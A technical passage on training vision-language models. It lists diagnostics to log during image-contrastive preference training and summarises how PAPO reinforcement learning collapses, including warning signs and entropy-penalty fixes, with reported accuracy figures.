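1. **The preferred answer's implicit reward under the true image**, with the share of pairs for which it is negative. If 60 pairs have a reward of 0.5 and 40 have −0.3, the average is a healthy-looking 0.18, although 40% of the correct answers have become less probable.
2. **The same answer's reward under the rejected image.** If this falls while the reward under the true image rises or stays level, the training is working as intended. If both fall, increase the weight of the anchor, lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier checkpoint.
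3. **The rejected answer's reward under the true image.** This shows whether the response-preference term is separating the answers by making good ones more probable or only by making bad ones less so.
4. **Each loss term.** In run B, the anchor loss rose while the combined loss fell, so the total alone would have looked healthy.
5. **The length and coverage of fresh descriptions** of the same 100 or so images, every few hundred steps. Log-probabilities of fixed answers can't show that the model has started to write shorter ones.

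### Collapse in reinforcement learning

PAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for producing different outputs with full and masked images, can fail much more severely. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with different weights $\kappa$ on this reward. Average accuracy was 47.9% without the added reward, 49.9% with $\kappa = 0.02$ and 34.4% with $\kappa = 0.04$. After a collapse, the model inserts unrelated words into its reasoning.

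Some warning signs of collapse appear in the logs. The entropy of the model's outputs rises for both the full and the masked image, and more updates reach the algorithm's limit on a single change. As the collapse progresses, accuracy on the training problems falls, and so does the divergence between the two outputs, which the added reward was meant to increase.

Larger models collapse more easily. A weight of 0.02 was safe for the 3B model but made the 7B model collapse. Training also collapsed faster with completely black images than with partly masked ones. Each of three changes prevented collapse on the 7B model: a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, a penalty on the entropy with the full image, and penalties on both entropies. Penalizing both worked best, with an average accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 58.8% without PAPO. Penalizing only the entropy with the masked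 image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and at $\kappa = 0.04$ the model collapsed even with both penalties.

A model can also learn to pay attention to irrelevant images. The researchers tested for this by adding pictures of pure noise to the text-only questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. Models trained with PAPO did about as well as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, or better, so PAPO had not made them easier to distract. The same test would be easy to run after image-contrastive preference training.
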